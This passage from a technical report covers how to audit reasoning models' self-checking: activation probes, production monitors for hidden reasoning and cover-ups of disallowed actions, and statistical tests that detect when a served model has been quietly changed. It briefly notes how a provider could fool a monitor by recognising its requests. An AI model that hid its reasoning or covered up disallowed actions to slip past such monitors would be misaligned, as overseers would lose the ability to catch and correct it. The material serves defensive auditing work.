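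Pairs also simplify the score, which is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the clean transcript a higher probability of being right than the faulty one. The sample sizes calculated for injected errors therefore apply here too. Training the probes takes more examples, drawn from separate problems. Zhang and colleagues used up to 1,000 problems per set.

The behavioural test should take priority over even a well-made probe. If the model catches fewer errors than it used to, its self-checking has got worse, whatever its activations contain. The probe is more useful for finding the cause. If the model still has the error signal but doesn't use it, reconnecting it might be fairly easy, as the five-minute fine-tuning of the Llama model suggests, while restoring a signal that is gone would probably need much more training.

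### Monitors in production

Companies that run their own models can monitor activations continuously, not just during an audit. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers this increasingly urgent. Like AISI, its researchers worry about reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such reasoning than earlier Claude models.

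Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. The monitors are mainly meant to catch unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to cover up a disallowed action, rather than failed self-checks. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

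## Noticing that a served model has changed

Most users of a reasoning model reach it through a company's interface, so they can see its text output but not its weights or activations. The company can change or replace the model without telling them. Change detection tests whether a served model still behaves like an earlier version or the version the company claims to serve.

Tests for whether a served model has changed don't measure whether its self-checking works. If a company damaged the checking by quantizing the model before a user's first request, the service could pass every such test for years. A new version might also fail them all because it catches more errors than the old one.

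### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

If a service claims to run an open model, the user can download that model and compare its replies with the service's. But replies are generated partly at random, so even identical copies of a model rarely give the same reply. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring how typical each reply is.

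For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the test compares one reply from the service with 100 from the local copy. To score a reply, the local model ranks every possible token at each position from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply, so a reply made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. If the service's reply scores higher than 37 of the 100 local ones, its percentile is 0.37.

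When both models are the same, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²,

where *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest of the *n* percentiles. If too many replies fall at one end, ω² is large and the test flags the service. The cut-off allows about 5% false alarms.

Zhu and colleagues simulated services that answered some requests with a quantized version of the model, and varied that share from none to all. The table gives the chance of an alarm, averaged over those shares. The second method compares the replies character by character, and the third applies a simpler statistical test to the same scores.

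| Quantized version | Rank-based test | Text comparison | Simpler score test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |

All three methods effectively failed to detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, since a test with no ability to detect changes would still score about 0.05 from false alarms. Mathematics prompts didn't improve detection. The effect of 8-bit quantization on self-checking is unknown, so these methods could miss a change that degrades it. The replies also stopped after 30 tokens, long before a reasoning model would normally check anything.

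Fine-tuning was easier to detect. When the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on 500 examples, the rank-based test detected the change within the first pass through the data.

### Comparing a service with its own past

Many companies keep their weights private, so users have no trusted copy to download. Users can instead record how the service behaves now and compare that with how it behaves later.

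Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some services return them for the five to 20 most likely tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. The values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of server load and hardware, so they average ten requests from each period and calculate

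*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ(before) − *ā*ᵢ(after)|,

where *ā*ᵢ is the average log-probability of token *i* and *m* is the number of tokens. To judge whether *S* is large, they shuffle the 20 results into two random groups many times and count how often the random groups differ by as much as the real ones.

Even a prompt like "x" works, because fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, which slightly alters its response to almost anything. Across 290 altered versions of five models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the removal of about one weight in 1,000. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, testing a service every hour would cost 14 cents a year.

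LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning, was harder to detect. One LoRA step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary fine-tuning step, although 256 LoRA steps changed them about as much as one ordinary step. The benchmark didn't include quantization, so it isn't clear whether log-probability tracking would have detected the 8-bit models that the rank-based test missed.

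The main obstacle is access. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, only 23% of working endpoints (each being one model as served by one company) returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that uses few tokens and needs only the returned text.

The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. If their logits differ by Δ, the odds between them are e^(Δ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Suppose a small change in the weights creates a difference of 0.01 between the logits of two tied tokens. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.2%. At a temperature of 0.002, it rises to 99.3%, so a service that used to return either token now nearly always returns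 the same one.

Rounding and small fluctuations on the servers make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one reply. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and later request three more replies to each. If the ties are unchanged, each prompt has a one-in-four chance of giving the same token all three times, but all five would do so in only about one test in 1,000.

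The method detected changes with an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. At the same cost, the next-best text-only method reached 0.61. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On two others, the service hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token the model wrote.

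### Allowing for honest differences

An honest company may serve the advertised model with a different temperature, a penalty for repeating words, or its own system prompt. In *API-TAIL* (October 2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues try to allow for these differences. Their method needs only text from the service, but the user must have the claimed model's weights.

The local model reads each reply and calculates how surprising it is:

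*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t* (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the surprise the local model would expect there, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A typical reply has a *z* near zero. A serving choice such as a higher temperature shifts all the replies together, so the method picks the temperature that brings the total of the *z* values closest to zero. It then counts the replies whose *z* is still above 3. These are more likely to come from another model.

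To set the limit, the researchers ran the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They chose a count that genuine replies from the model would exceed in no more than about 5% of audits under any configuration. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven out of 200.

On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate per audit never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers also simulated services that answered 10% of requests with another model, using six substitute models in 16 settings. With 200 requests, the method caught at least 69% of the substitutions in 13 of the 16 settings. With the same allowance for honest differences, the rank-based test and the text comparison caught none in the settings where the researchers tried them. One audit cost less than 16 cents in service charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

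The hardest substitute to detect was the model's own previous release. With replies of up to 400 tokens from the developer's platform, the method never caught a 10% substitution.

API-TAIL is also designed to accept some of the changes that matter for hollow checking. It counts 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the model as legitimate, and endpoints that served 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short replies. That is reasonable for detecting whether a company has swapped in a different model, but it makes a pass very weak evidence that quantization has left self-checking intact.

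### Harmless alarms and quiet losses

Many alarms have trivial causes. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the text comparison flagged one Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. Once they restored the space, the flag rate fell to 21%. Log-probability tracking raised an alarm at another provider when the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text. API-TAIL flagged an endpoint in 79% to 99% of audits, depending on the kind of request, apparently because the endpoint's operator had added a system prompt.

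With a false-alarm rate of 6.9% per audit, weekly audits would produce three or four false alarms a year. To limit false alarms in hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

Conversely, a large loss of checking may barely change the statistics of a model's text. Suppose a 5,000-token transcript contains ten checks, one in 20 checks follows an error, and the share of errors the model flags falls from 60% to 15%. The loss then affects an average of one verdict in every two transcripts. Each affected verdict adds about 0.53 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of disagreement used earlier for quantized models, which averages about 0.27 per transcript. A harmless change of style that adds 0.001 per token would add 5 per transcript, nearly 20 times as much.

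Training that weakened a model's checking would probably change other words in its output too, so a sensitive test might well detect it. But the size of the detected change would be a poor guide to how many errors the model now misses. A company could also hide a change by recognising a monitor's requests and answering them with the old model, which would be easy if every request were the letter "x".

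### Following up an alarm

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a cheap first test that triggers a deeper investigation. For self-checking, that means measuring detection and false alarms again and comparing them with results saved before the first test indicated a change.

1. Repeat the change test at different times and, if possible, from different accounts, to see whether the change persists.
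2. Look for an ordinary explanation in the company's list of changes, and confirm that the temperature, system prompt and amount of reasoning haven't changed.
3. Repeat the stored tests of checking with the same errors, clean controls and settings. If the service allows users to edit the transcript, these can include error injection. If not, the user can repeat problems on which the model used to make and correct mistakes, and ask it to grade stored solutions.
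4. Compare the detection and false-alarm rates with the baseline, treating the old version as the reference model.

The user has to collect a large enough baseline in advance, because the old version may no longer be available after an alarm. The earlier calculation required about 136 errors per version for an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 80% to 65%. If the baseline contained only 50 errors, even unlimited tests of the new version would give slightly less than an 80% chance, assuming separate samples.

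Detecting a change from ordinary task scores takes far larger samples. If a model solves about half of 50 coding tasks, the standard error is 7 points, so its score can easily move by that much from one day to the next by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall from 50%, the user would need about 4,350 tasks per version, again with separate samples.

It also makes sense to repeat the checking tests on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm, since some quantized models escape change detection.

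### Changes in services people use

One study tracked log-probabilities from 189 endpoints, some for several months, and found 37 suspected changes that users might not have known about. All but three affected open models. Two companies told the researchers that they couldn't discuss the changes, and two others didn't reply. In one case, the most likely first token from a service running DeepSeek-R1 changed. The study didn't test whether the model still caught its errors.

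The cheaper text-based method found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-weight one. The company had disclosed the change, but someone who kept using the old model name could easily have missed it.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of accidental degradation, covering three faults in 2025 and three changes in 2026 that made its products worse.

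| Cause | Main models affected | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for longer texts | Sonnet 4 | August 5 – September 4, 2025 |
| Misconfigured servers made unsuitable tokens likely | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 – September 2, 2025 |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5 | August 26 – September 5, 2025 |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 4 – April 7, 2026 |
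| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 26 – April 10, 2026 |
| An instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | April 16 – April 20, 2026 |

Users' reports helped Anthropic find the first faults, according to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025). Those users' reports were a reason to investigate, but they don't measure how much worse the models had become. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic blamed the bugs alone, though some users had suspected that it was saving money when demand was high.

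Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. An unofficial summary of McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's technical account, gives several reasons, including that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If so, working self-checking may have helped hide the faults, because the model corrected some of the resulting errors before they affected benchmark scores, though nobody reported how often this happened.

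A small outside monitor could have missed the routing fault too. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so 15 independent requests would have had an 11% chance of including at least one affected request. Routing was also "sticky", meaning later requests tended to go to the same server as the first. A tester who started on a working server could have stayed there while other users had trouble.

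The 2026 changes affected Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and two related products. Fortune (2026) reported that company representatives first attributed the complaints to announced changes meant to reduce delays and token use. Anthropic then published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company had deliberately lowered the reasoning effort and explained this to users, but a bug had caused the deletion of earlier reasoning.

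The bug is more relevant to self-checking. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. A model in this state could still write "let me verify", but it would have less of its own reasoning to check. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

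The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. None of the published accounts, from 2025 or 2026, reports measuring self-checking.

All three 2026 changes were in the products built around the model, and Anthropic says its API was unaffected. A monitor that tested only the API would probably have missed them. To detect such changes, users would have to test the product they use, including its standing instructions and its handling of long sessions.

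Other companies' notices can be much less informative. In a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, posted on October 27, 2026, OpenAI initially said only that it was investigating a potential issue. "Degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow or failed requests, so the notice isn't evidence that the model's answers got worse.

### What file hashes and signatures establish

Anyone who has the weights can check the files directly with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the one the developer published, the file is almost certainly the developer's.

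An attacker who can replace the file might also replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature protects against this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and users verify the signature with the matching public key. As long as the private key stays secret and users have the right public key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

Neither method tests how well the model checks its work. A developer can publish and sign a model that appears to check its work but doesn't, and its hash will still match. A mismatch doesn't prove damage either, since even careful quantization changes the file and therefore the hash.

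A hash also covers only the weights file. The software that runs the model can still quantize the weights as it loads them, change the system prompt or choose tokens incorrectly. At least five of Anthropic's six problems came from settings or software around the model, so the weights could have passed a hash check throughout.

Users of a remote service can't compute the hash, so they have to trust the company to report the hash of the file it is running. Cryptographic proofs could reduce that need for trust. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a system called zkLLM can prove which model produced a reply, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. A faster method, TOPLOC, still needs the company's cooperation.

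Hashes are more useful when an auditor records them with the results of a behavioural test. If a model passes an error-injection test, a later user can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file, then run it with the same software and settings.
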